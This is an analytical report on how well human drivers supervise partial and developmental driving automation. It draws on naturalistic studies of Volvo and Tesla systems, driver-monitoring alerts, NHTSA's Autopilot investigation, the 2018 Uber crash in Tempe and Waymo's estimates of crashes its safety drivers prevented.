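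## Drivers observed using partial automation on public roads

In naturalistic driving studies, researchers put cameras and data loggers in ordinary cars and record everyday trips for weeks or months. The participants know about the cameras, but no experimenter stages a failure or tells them when to use the automation. Dangerous failures are rare in everyday driving, so researchers look mainly for signs of inattention, such as handling a phone, and can only infer how many failures drivers would miss.

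Much of the evidence comes from one project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) describes its method, which combines video of the driver and the road with data from the vehicle. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has analysed many of the recordings with MIT.

### How researchers measure distraction

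In *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), trained analysts coded what the driver was doing in each second of video. They looked for visual-manual tasks, which require a hand and usually the eyes, such as typing on a phone, eating, grooming or using the touchscreen. A task counted if it lasted at least half a second.

Researchers define distraction differently, so percentages from different studies are not comparable. Reagan and colleagues counted using the touchscreen or the steering-wheel buttons as distraction. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, counted both as driving-related in a Tesla, because its single screen shows the car's speed and entertainment, and they could not tell from the video which the driver was using.

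Both teams also had to leave out footage that was too dark to code, so the results mostly describe daytime driving, although takeovers are probably harder at night. A distracted driver may still notice a hazard, since someone drinking coffee can be looking straight ahead.

### Four weeks in a Volvo

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent a Volvo S90 to ten volunteers. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds steering. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With cruise control alone, they did so no more than when driving manually.

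The researchers recoded the video after finding errors. According to the correction in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month of using Pilot Assist as at the beginning. That comparison seems to be wrong, because in the 2024 analysis, which includes the same ten people, the odds after a month were 17 times higher than in manual driving and about ten times higher than in the first two weeks. Even then, their hands were off the wheel for only 6% of the time they used Pilot Assist.

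The 2024 analysis added 19 drivers, bringing the total to 29 drivers and about 8,600 miles on motorways and similar roads around Boston. Volvo changed the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of time each group spent on visual-manual tasks.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
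|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers, original software) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers, first update) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers, both updates) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, and later more distracted, but the evidence for this change is weak. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so its 24.7% represents roughly nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar tasks by ten people. In group A, the increase in all visual-manual tasks combined could have been due to chance.

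Group C's drivers drove more than the earlier groups and provided much more data. From the start, they were about twice as distracted with Pilot Assist as without it. Their training emphasised the system's benefits, while the earlier groups' training had emphasised its limits. Reagan could not say whether the software updates explained the differences, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

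Drivers also chose when to use Pilot Assist. If they switched it on in light traffic, where they would have been more willing to eat or check a phone anyway, the comparison overstates the effect of the automation. Reagan and colleagues also discuss contrasting on-road research by McDonnell and colleagues, in which drivers who had practiced for six weeks had a higher workload with partial automation than when driving manually.

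### Where Autopilot drivers look

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) used the length of drivers' glances away from the road as a measure of attention. It compared glances before and after drivers switched off Autopilot in 290 non-emergency cases on highways. ScienceAlert reported that 22% of glances down or towards the centre of the dashboard lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4% with it off.

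Drivers did not make up for these long glances by looking at the road for longer afterwards. But people often take over because they are about to exit or traffic is getting heavier, both of which are also reasons to look ahead, so part of the difference may come from the change in driving situation.

### Evidence that Autopilot drivers stay vigilant

Fridman and colleagues (2019), in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, reached a much more favourable conclusion from MIT's recordings. They reviewed 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and found about 8,700 "tricky situations", meaning challenging scenarios that called for a response. Several people watched each one until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they judged that the driver had in every case. The researchers called this "functional vigilance".

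According to Rei's summary in *MIT Study*, the recordings covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot. Drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of the tricky situations, and responded quickly once it had developed in another 4.5%. The summary lists the remaining 4.9% as "other".

Drivers missed none of these 8,700 situations. If the situations were a random sample of Autopilot's failures, the probability of a driver missing one would almost certainly be below one in 2,900. By comparison, 28% of drivers on the Volvo test track hit the object in front of them.

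The sample was not random, because the researchers looked for tricky situations only around the moments when Autopilot was switched off. A driver who missed a hazard but did not hit it would usually have left Autopilot on, and so would not appear in the data. NHTSA's nine poor-visibility crashes have the opposite bias, because every driver in them had failed.

The recordings also contained no crashes, but they covered only about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every half million miles, so an average driver would probably have had none over that distance either.

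Tricky situations came up about once every 13 miles on Autopilot, often enough for drivers to learn to expect them. Drivers could handle these very well and still miss a failure they had never seen before, such as Autopilot not braking for the crossing lorry at Williston.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* also objects that the participants may have been more careful than typical drivers, especially with cameras pointed at them. Some were Tesla owners recruited partly through online forums for enthusiasts. Others borrowed a car from MIT after a check of their driving record and more training than a normal buyer gets.

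Fridman and colleagues suggested that Autopilot's flaws might have helped, since drivers who had seen it make mistakes knew when to be careful. That fits the simulator studies in which people became more vigilant after their system missed hazards. If they are right, the finding might not hold for later software that fails less often.

The two MIT papers are compatible. A driver can look down for three seconds on an empty road and still take over in good time before a junction. Fridman and colleagues deliberately counted this ability to choose when to pay attention as part of vigilance. It helps with hazards that drivers can anticipate, but does little for a driver who is looking at a phone when the car unexpectedly veers out of its lane.

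### How cars monitor attention

Manufacturers try to limit inattention by having the car monitor the driver. Many cars measure torque, the small turning force a hand applies to the steering wheel. Some use touch sensors, and others use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes. If the car detects no sign of attention, it gives increasingly urgent warnings, and some cars eventually slow down and lock the driver out of the partial automation.

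Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention, because a light hand on the wheel may not register and a driver can nudge the wheel without looking up. *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* (2018) found no relationship between having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road among 16 Tesla owners observed over three days.

Keeping a hand on the wheel can help drivers take over sooner. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied 14 people who used a hands-free Level 2 system on public roads. When the system switched itself off, drivers took 2.4 seconds to take over if their hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds if they had a hand on it. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 17 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds.

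A camera comes closer to measuring the driver's attention, but it can't detect whether the driver has understood the scene. In the Volvo test-track study, the drivers who crashed were looking at the object they hit.

Cars also differ in how long they take to respond to an inattentive driver. In tests for IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, a driver looked away from the road while holding a foam block in both hands. Lexus's Teammate system gave visual and audible alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven other systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers more than 400 metres in that time.

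### How drivers adapt to reminders

Mueller and colleagues studied how drivers respond to such alerts over time. For a month, 14 drivers who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 whose Autopilot monitored them only through steering torque. They covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles.

In the first stage, a blue light flashed and a message appeared on the central screen, without sound, for up to about 15 seconds. One tone followed, then two. In the last stage, a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down, and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

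| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Alerts that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

The drivers had learned how the system worked, and they let the silent alert come more often but usually stopped it before the tones began. In the periods around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from the first week to the fourth. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. The share of time spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 percentage points, as did glances away from both the road and the screen.

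Alerts to hold the steering wheel drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage alert and 56% of the time during it, because many were reading the screen. In about half of these cases, they already had a hand on the wheel. In 3% of all alerts, they satisfied the wheel's torque sensor with a knee or another part of the body.

The strictest measure, the lockout, did seem to change behaviour. The system locked drivers out 16 times, nine of them in the first week and only one in the fourth. But one driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts, so the decline may mostly reflect how that person learned. Mueller and colleagues conclude that stricter safeguards could teach better habits, since drivers clearly learn whatever the system enforces.

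The researchers examined only the periods around alerts, so they did not measure how attentive drivers were over whole trips. They also observed drivers for only a month, in cars that did not yet use the cabin camera to monitor attention.

### Phone use in Tesla's supervised system

Tesla now uses the cabin camera to track drivers' eyes, Electrek reports, and five attention violations can lead to suspension from Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025). But Tesla has also relaxed its requirements for drivers. When a Tesla owner asked chief executive Elon Musk on 4 December 2025 whether FSD version 14.2.1 allowed texting while driving, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

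Texting while driving is illegal in every US state except Montana, and the driver is liable. Tesla's FSD remained a Level 2 system, and Tesla's conditions had not changed by November 2026. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that the fine print of an advertisement featuring a 93-year-old still requires the driver to watch the road.

Drivers are less likely to be needed in quiet traffic, which is a reason to let them look away only then. But if the car relies on its own cameras to identify quiet traffic, one error can cause both the software and the driver to miss a hazard. A car that fails to detect a stopped lorry may classify the road as clear and allow phone use just when the driver needs to look up.

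None of the naturalistic studies described here covers this arrangement. Some Tesla owners now use FSD for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Drivers in the studies used older systems, mostly on motorways, and for much less of their driving.

### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation and the 2023 recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit emergency vehicles parked on the road. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. These 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

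NHTSA found that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the crashes it examined, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. Most drivers in the crashes it analysed braked or steered too late or not at all. These drivers had more time than those on the Volvo track, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain their crashes. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how easy it was to rely on.

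In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there with Autopilot. It disputed NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent alerts, additional checks when a driver switched on Autosteer away from motorways, and suspensions for repeated inattention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update was enough, because cars that had it had also crashed. NHTSA noted that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse that part.

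The investigation found that many drivers failed as backups when they had time to act. Neither it nor the poor-visibility cases could show how often drivers succeed.

Reports of fatal crashes in 2026 have the same limit and contain less detail. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y that turned left and killed a teacher. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y that left an interstate in Missouri. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man.

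Tesla reported that driver assistance had been engaged in all three crashes, and redacted its filings on the two that happened on highways. NHTSA's reporting rules cover any crash in which such a system was in use within the previous 30 seconds, so "engaged" does not prove that the software was steering at impact. It also doesn't show whether the driver was looking at the road or tried to intervene.

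### Insurance claims and crash rates

Insurance data include the cars that did not crash. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, studied BMW and Nissan vehicles in 2021, and IIHS later studied them again. IIHS reports that partial automation provided no safety benefit beyond crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. Its president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

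A modest benefit or harm could still have gone unnoticed, because these studies compare cars that have the system with cars that don't, whether or not the driver was using it. The drivers in *Rinse and repeat* used Pilot Assist for about 23% of their time on limited-access roads, which carry about a third of US traffic. If owners used such systems at that rate on limited-access roads and never used them elsewhere, the systems would be active for about 8% of all driving. A 20% change in crashes during use would then change the total by less than 2%.

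A company can avoid this dilution by counting crashes per mile with the system on, but comparing that rate with manual driving is still misleading because drivers use the system more on motorways, where crashes are less frequent. Suppose, with invented figures, that motorways have 0.5 crashes per million miles and other roads have 2, with or without automation. If 90% of automated miles and 30% of manual miles are on motorways, the automated rate is 0.65 crashes per million miles and the manual rate is 1.55, so automation appears to cut crashes by more than half although it has no effect.

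A fair comparison would have to match road type, weather, car age and the kind of driver. It would also have to allow for drivers who switch the automation off when driving gets difficult, since a crash that follows may be counted under manual driving.

### Separating the human from the automation

Even a perfectly fair crash rate would describe only the car and the driver together. It is Koopman and Osyk's product plus a term for all other crashes:

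crashes per mile = f × q + g

Here f is the number of failures per mile that would cause a crash if nobody intervened, q is the miss probability, and g includes crashes that drivers cause by overriding working software. Very different values of f and q can produce the same crash rate, as in these invented numbers with g set to zero.

| Miles per dangerous failure | Failures that the driver misses | Miles per crash with a driver | Miles per crash with nobody watching |
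|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 500,000 | 50% | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

In the first row, the driver prevents 99 out of 100 crashes, so letting drivers use their phones could be disastrous. In the last row, the driver prevents only half, and the software is 50 times better. The car crashes once every million miles in both rows, so that rate alone isn't enough to tell which row is accurate.

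To estimate q, an analyst also needs the number of crashes that drivers prevented. If c is the number of crashes that followed an automation failure and s is the number of failures that a driver corrected in time, then q = c / (c + s). Manufacturers can log every takeover, but they have to judge which takeovers prevented a crash, as companies with test cars do.

That judgement can change the estimated miss probability more than twentyfold. Suppose Fridman and colleagues' recordings had contained one crash caused by a missed failure. Counting all of the roughly 8,700 tricky situations as crashes that the driver prevented would give a miss probability of about one in 8,700. But most of those drivers acted before anything had gone wrong, so Autopilot might have coped without them. Counting only the 4.5% of situations in which the driver responded to a problem that had already developed would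 give about one in 390.

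## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car on a mapped 18-kilometre loop, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat alone at the wheel. The car recorded the software's decisions and where Vasquez was looking, so investigators could determine to a fraction of a second when the software and the driver each failed.

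### The last six seconds

The times in this table come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
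| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software assumes is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Changes the classification to a stationary vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will drive along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the classification to a bicycle | Looking down |
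| 1.5 | Changes it to an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes it to a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at about 63 kilometres per hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed before the impact, mostly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

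Vasquez began to steer about a second after looking up. The alert almost certainly did not prompt this, because it sounded less than a fifth of a second before the wheel moved. Once she was looking at the road, she responded quickly by the standards of the takeover experiments, in which drivers with three seconds of warning took 1.14 seconds on average.

### Why the software did not brake

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the record of Herzberg's steady walk across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

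An attentive person would probably not have made this mistake. Someone who sees a woman pushing a bicycle across the road can tell that she is crossing without deciding whether she counts as a vehicle or a cyclist. Radar and lidar work in the dark and had detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to interpret the data correctly, and people usually find that kind of interpretation easy. In terms of the covariance formula, this was a demand on which a human backup could have been much better than average, if the human could see her.

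The software recognised the emergency too late to avoid a collision within its own braking limits. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software waited one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. Uber wanted the delay to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. If braking within the limits could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact.

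IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the system as alerting the driver while it suppressed braking. But according to the NTSB's final report, the car gave no alert when the suppression began. Vasquez therefore had no warning during the only second the software gave her to act.

When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, if it had started braking immediately, within its limits, instead of a second later, it would have hit Herzberg at about 56 kilometres per hour instead of 63. The gain is small because, at the permitted rate of increase, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. Uber later quadrupled that rate, which would have cut the impact speed to about 37 kilometres per hour. To avoid the collision altogether, the software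 would have had to detect the emergency sooner or brake harder than Uber allowed.

### Where Vasquez was looking

The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez spent nearly 11 of those 31.5 minutes (34%) looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the previous lap. In about the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

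A video service's records show that Vasquez's account was streaming a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. The cabin camera had filmed her putting a phone in the bottom of the console before the drive. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. Green's *Death By Uber 4* reports that she said she had been using the messaging app Slack for work. The phone's screen was out of the camera's view, so the evidence that she was watching the show is strong but indirect. Either activity would have distracted her from the road.

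Investigators found no evidence of fatigue. Vasquez had been at the wheel for only about 45 minutes, and a police expert who examined her at the scene saw no reason to test for alcohol or drugs. The 26.5-second look came early in the drive, which fits complacency or an established habit better than a vigilance decrement.

The safety driver's experience gave her reasons to trust the car. She had run the loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* puts her total time in that mode at 152 hours. Uber's cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times. In CityLab's *Self-Driving Uber Investigation Reveals Handoff Problem* (2018), former operators described long shifts on repetitive loops, and one who had worked in Pittsburgh said that months without incident made it hard to stay fully vigilant.

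On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If the car had sounded a similar alert when lidar detected the unknown object, 5.2 seconds before impact, the same response time would have left her 2.2 seconds, enough to stop. But alerts for every object the car could not identify might be constant, and operators might learn to ignore them.

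### Whether a watching driver could have stopped

Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, police placed an officer in dark clothing, with a bicycle, near the edge of the road. A second officer drove the car involved in the crash towards the site at 8 kilometres per hour and could see the first officer from 194 metres (637 feet) away. At its speed before the crash, the car would have taken almost ten seconds to travel that distance.

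The test overstates how far away a real driver would have noticed Herzberg, since the officer was moving slowly and knew what to look for. But a driver would have needed far less than 194 metres to stop. At the maximum braking that police measured on that road, the car could stop in about 21 metres. If a driver took 2.4 seconds to respond, the average for people supervising automation in Merat and Jamson's simulator study, the car would travel another 47 metres first. A driver who noticed Herzberg from about 70 metres away, roughly a third of the distance in the test, could have stopped in time.

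When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was still coming out of a slight curve, where drivers tend to keep their eyes on their own lane. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 metres from Herzberg and she was entering the next lane. The NTSB calculates that a driver could have prevented the collision by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar detection. It concludes that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

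This estimate is cautious. It subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time to impact, but a braking car covers only half the distance it would at a steady speed. The car would still stop in time if full braking began 21 metres away, about 1.1 seconds before the expected impact. That leaves about 2.8 seconds to respond after the curve instead of 1.9, less a few tenths of a second for the brakes to take hold.

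Green, who has worked as an expert witness, argues that many or most ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg too. She wore a dark coat, her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car, and she approached from the side where drivers would not expect anyone to cross. In the car's video, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. A driver who could see no better than the cameras would have had less than a second left to respond. But investigators who visited the road at night found it considerably brighter than it looks in the video.

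The experiments support a position between these two. On the Volvo test track, drivers who trusted the car began to steer only about 1.1 seconds before reaching an object in plain view, which would have been the last possible moment in Tempe. An operator who had completed 73 uneventful laps could have looked straight at Herzberg and waited for the car to brake. An attentive operator would therefore have had a good chance of preventing the death, but might still have failed. Green's further claim that looking away had no effect on the outcome goes well beyond this evidence. Vasquez was looking at the console for five of the last six seconds, so the backup failed through inattention before poor visibility could matter.

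### How the other safeguards depended on the operator

The Volvo came with City Safety, a factory-installed system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the automated driving system was in control. Uber did this because its radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems.

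Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, in 20 variants of Herzberg's speed and direction. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 variants, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the top speed at which City Safety could respond to pedestrians, so the real system might have done worse. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, which also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

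Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one sat at the wheel and the other sat in the passenger seat, noting the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet that made note-taking simpler, so that it could run more cars. Vasquez switched to working alone on 25 October. Fortune (2019) reports that Cruise, a rival developer, used two people. The evidence on whether two people monitor better than one is mixed, but a second operator would at least have seen Vasquez watching television.

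Uber could have caught the behaviour on video, since each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its written policy called for dismissal. Because recordings were rarely checked, the true number of violators was probably higher. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

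Uber usually checked a recording only after someone had reported a possible violation, and it relied partly on operators to report one another. By removing the second operator, Uber probably weakened the video checks as well, because a lone operator had no colleague in the car to report violations.

Several safeguards were nominally in place to keep a software error from harming a pedestrian, but most of them depended on the operator. The software withheld braking partly to give the operator time to act. Uber could accept a car without City Safety because the operator was supposed to be watching. The operator's inattention therefore acted much like a common cause of failure, since it disabled the human safeguard and also removed the justification for leaving the others weak.

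### Uber's changes after the crash

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 kilometres per hour. The table compares its arrangements before and after.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| City Safety | Off in autonomous mode | On |
| Emergency braking | Suppressed for one second, and never used only to soften an impact | Immediate, including to soften an impact |
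| Reclassified objects | Earlier positions discarded | Earlier positions kept |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | Crossing not considered a goal | Crossing considered a possible goal |
| Cabin camera | Supervisors rarely checked recordings | Chime after several seconds of looking away, and a report to the supervisor |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours per shift |

Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would control the brakes in an emergency, so that City Safety could stay on. These changes resolved within months the conflict that had led Uber to switch it off. Uber also set up its first separate safety department.

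Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Engineers already knew which case the software had to handle, so the result shows that they had fixed this error but gives little evidence of how often the new software would make others. Uber also introduced the second operator, the camera and the lower speed together, so no one can isolate the effect of the second operator.

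### The probable cause and the question of blame

In November 2019 the NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and not guarding against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also found that the crash was partly due to Herzberg crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and to Arizona not overseeing testing sufficiently.

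Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car. IEEE Spectrum reports that the state's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles had met only twice. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and that federal regulators make safety reports mandatory for anyone testing on public roads.

Green argues that the agency contradicted its own analysis by naming the operator as the probable cause. The investigators had written that people are very poor at monitoring automation and that complacency is a predictable result. Uber had far more time and knowledge with which to prevent the death, and it had increased the risk by removing the second operator. Green suspects that investigators name whatever human act came last as the probable cause, and notes that they did not apply even this rule consistently,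 since Herzberg's crossing and the software's error were just as close in time to the impact.

The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, had given a partial answer years before Green wrote. IndustryWeek's *Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him as calling the failures of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem". By regulation, the agency's investigations do not assign blame. On this reading, the order of the causes describes how the crash happened, though many readers will take it as a ranking of guilt.

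Complacency can explain why an operator's attention drifts, but keeping a television show playing throughout a drive on public roads is a choice, and one that Uber prohibited in its rules and on posters. Green is right, though, that this choice was foreseeable. Uber had 254 operators in one city and had already caught 18 using phones, so it had to expect that some would do so on any given night.

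Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the safety driver, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because of the plea, no jury decided whether an attentive driver would have avoided the crash.

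### Estimating a miss probability from one crash

The Tempe crash shows that a trained safety driver with a clean record, working under a strict phone rule, can miss a dangerous failure that an attentive person could probably have caught. Estimating how often this happens would also require knowing how many similar crashes Uber's operators prevented.

Uber collected data that could have helped estimate that number. After each takeover, the tablet displayed two icons for ten seconds, and the operator was supposed to press "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous. The company could have counted the "Critical" takeovers across the fleet and checked in simulation which ones had prevented a crash.

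Uber recorded 37 other incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the crash that killed Herzberg. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. Once, a test car struck a bent post that leaned into its lane, so the operator had missed the system's failure, as in the Herzberg crash. Another time, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Human intervention can therefore cause a crash, although the alternative in this case might have been a head-on collision.

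Transport Topics quotes Sumwalt as saying that the crash was about automated driving tests in general, not only Uber's. The mechanism applies widely, since any developer can have software that fails silently and an operator who has learned to trust it. Uber's combination of a single operator and disabled factory automatic braking was less typical. A developer that kept two people in the car and left that braking on would have had a different probability of missing a hazard, but one crash is not enough to tell how different.

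The gaze record is more informative than the crash itself because it lets us estimate how often the operator would miss a dangerous failure. If such failures come at random moments, an operator who looks down for 34% of the driving time will be looking down when about a third of them occur. The operator would look up in time to catch some of these but would also miss some failures with their eyes up, so a miss probability of around a third is plausible for that trip. This estimate covers one operator on one evening, but Uber had cameras pointing at its operators throughout the fleet and could have made the same calculation for all of them before the fatal crash.

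## Measures to keep safety drivers effective, and how well they work

The Tempe crash is only part of the evidence on safety drivers, because a crash that a driver prevents rarely leads to an investigation. Waymo has tried to count the crashes its drivers prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact between a Waymo car and another road user or object around Phoenix in 2019, when the fleet drove 6.1 million miles with safety drivers. It also estimates how many more contacts there would have been if the drivers had never intervened.

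### Crashes that Waymo's drivers prevented

The estimate starts from disengagements, which Waymo defines as any time a car leaves automated mode. After each one, Waymo ran the software version that had been driving on the recorded sensor data to simulate what the car would have done over the next few seconds. If the simulated car crossed another road user's recorded path, a second model predicted how that person would have braked or swerved. Waymo counted a contact only if the two still collided, which happened in fewer than 0.1% of disengagements.

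| Drives with a safety driver | Events |
|---|---|
| Simulated contact that the driver avoided | 27 |
| Contact that would have been worse without the driver | 2 |
| Other actual contact | 17 |

Without safety drivers, the fleet would have had 46 contacts instead of 19, or one every 133,000 miles instead of one every 321,000. Seven of the 46 would have been severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and the drivers avoided or softened five of those.

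These counts give a rough range for the share of avoidable contacts that the drivers failed to prevent. The share is 41% (19 of 46) if they could have avoided all 17 of the other contacts, and 7% (two of 29) if they could have avoided none of them. The lower figure is probably closer, because in all 17 cases another road user ran into the Waymo car, usually from behind.

The simulation depends on assumptions about how other people would react. Waymo's model gives one fixed response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary, so the simulation may include some crashes that would not have happened and miss others that would have. In one case, a car approached at night on the wrong side of the road. The simulated Waymo car stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 47 kilometres per hour, because Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. Waymo built both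 the software and the model of other road users, so the count of 27 is the company's own estimate.

Nearly all of the events began with somebody else's mistake, such as a lorry running a stop sign, and an experienced driver can often see that coming. None of the simulated contacts involved the Waymo car running into a pedestrian, a cyclist or a fixed object, so the record is better evidence of defensive driving than of the ability to catch a silent failure like the one in Tempe.

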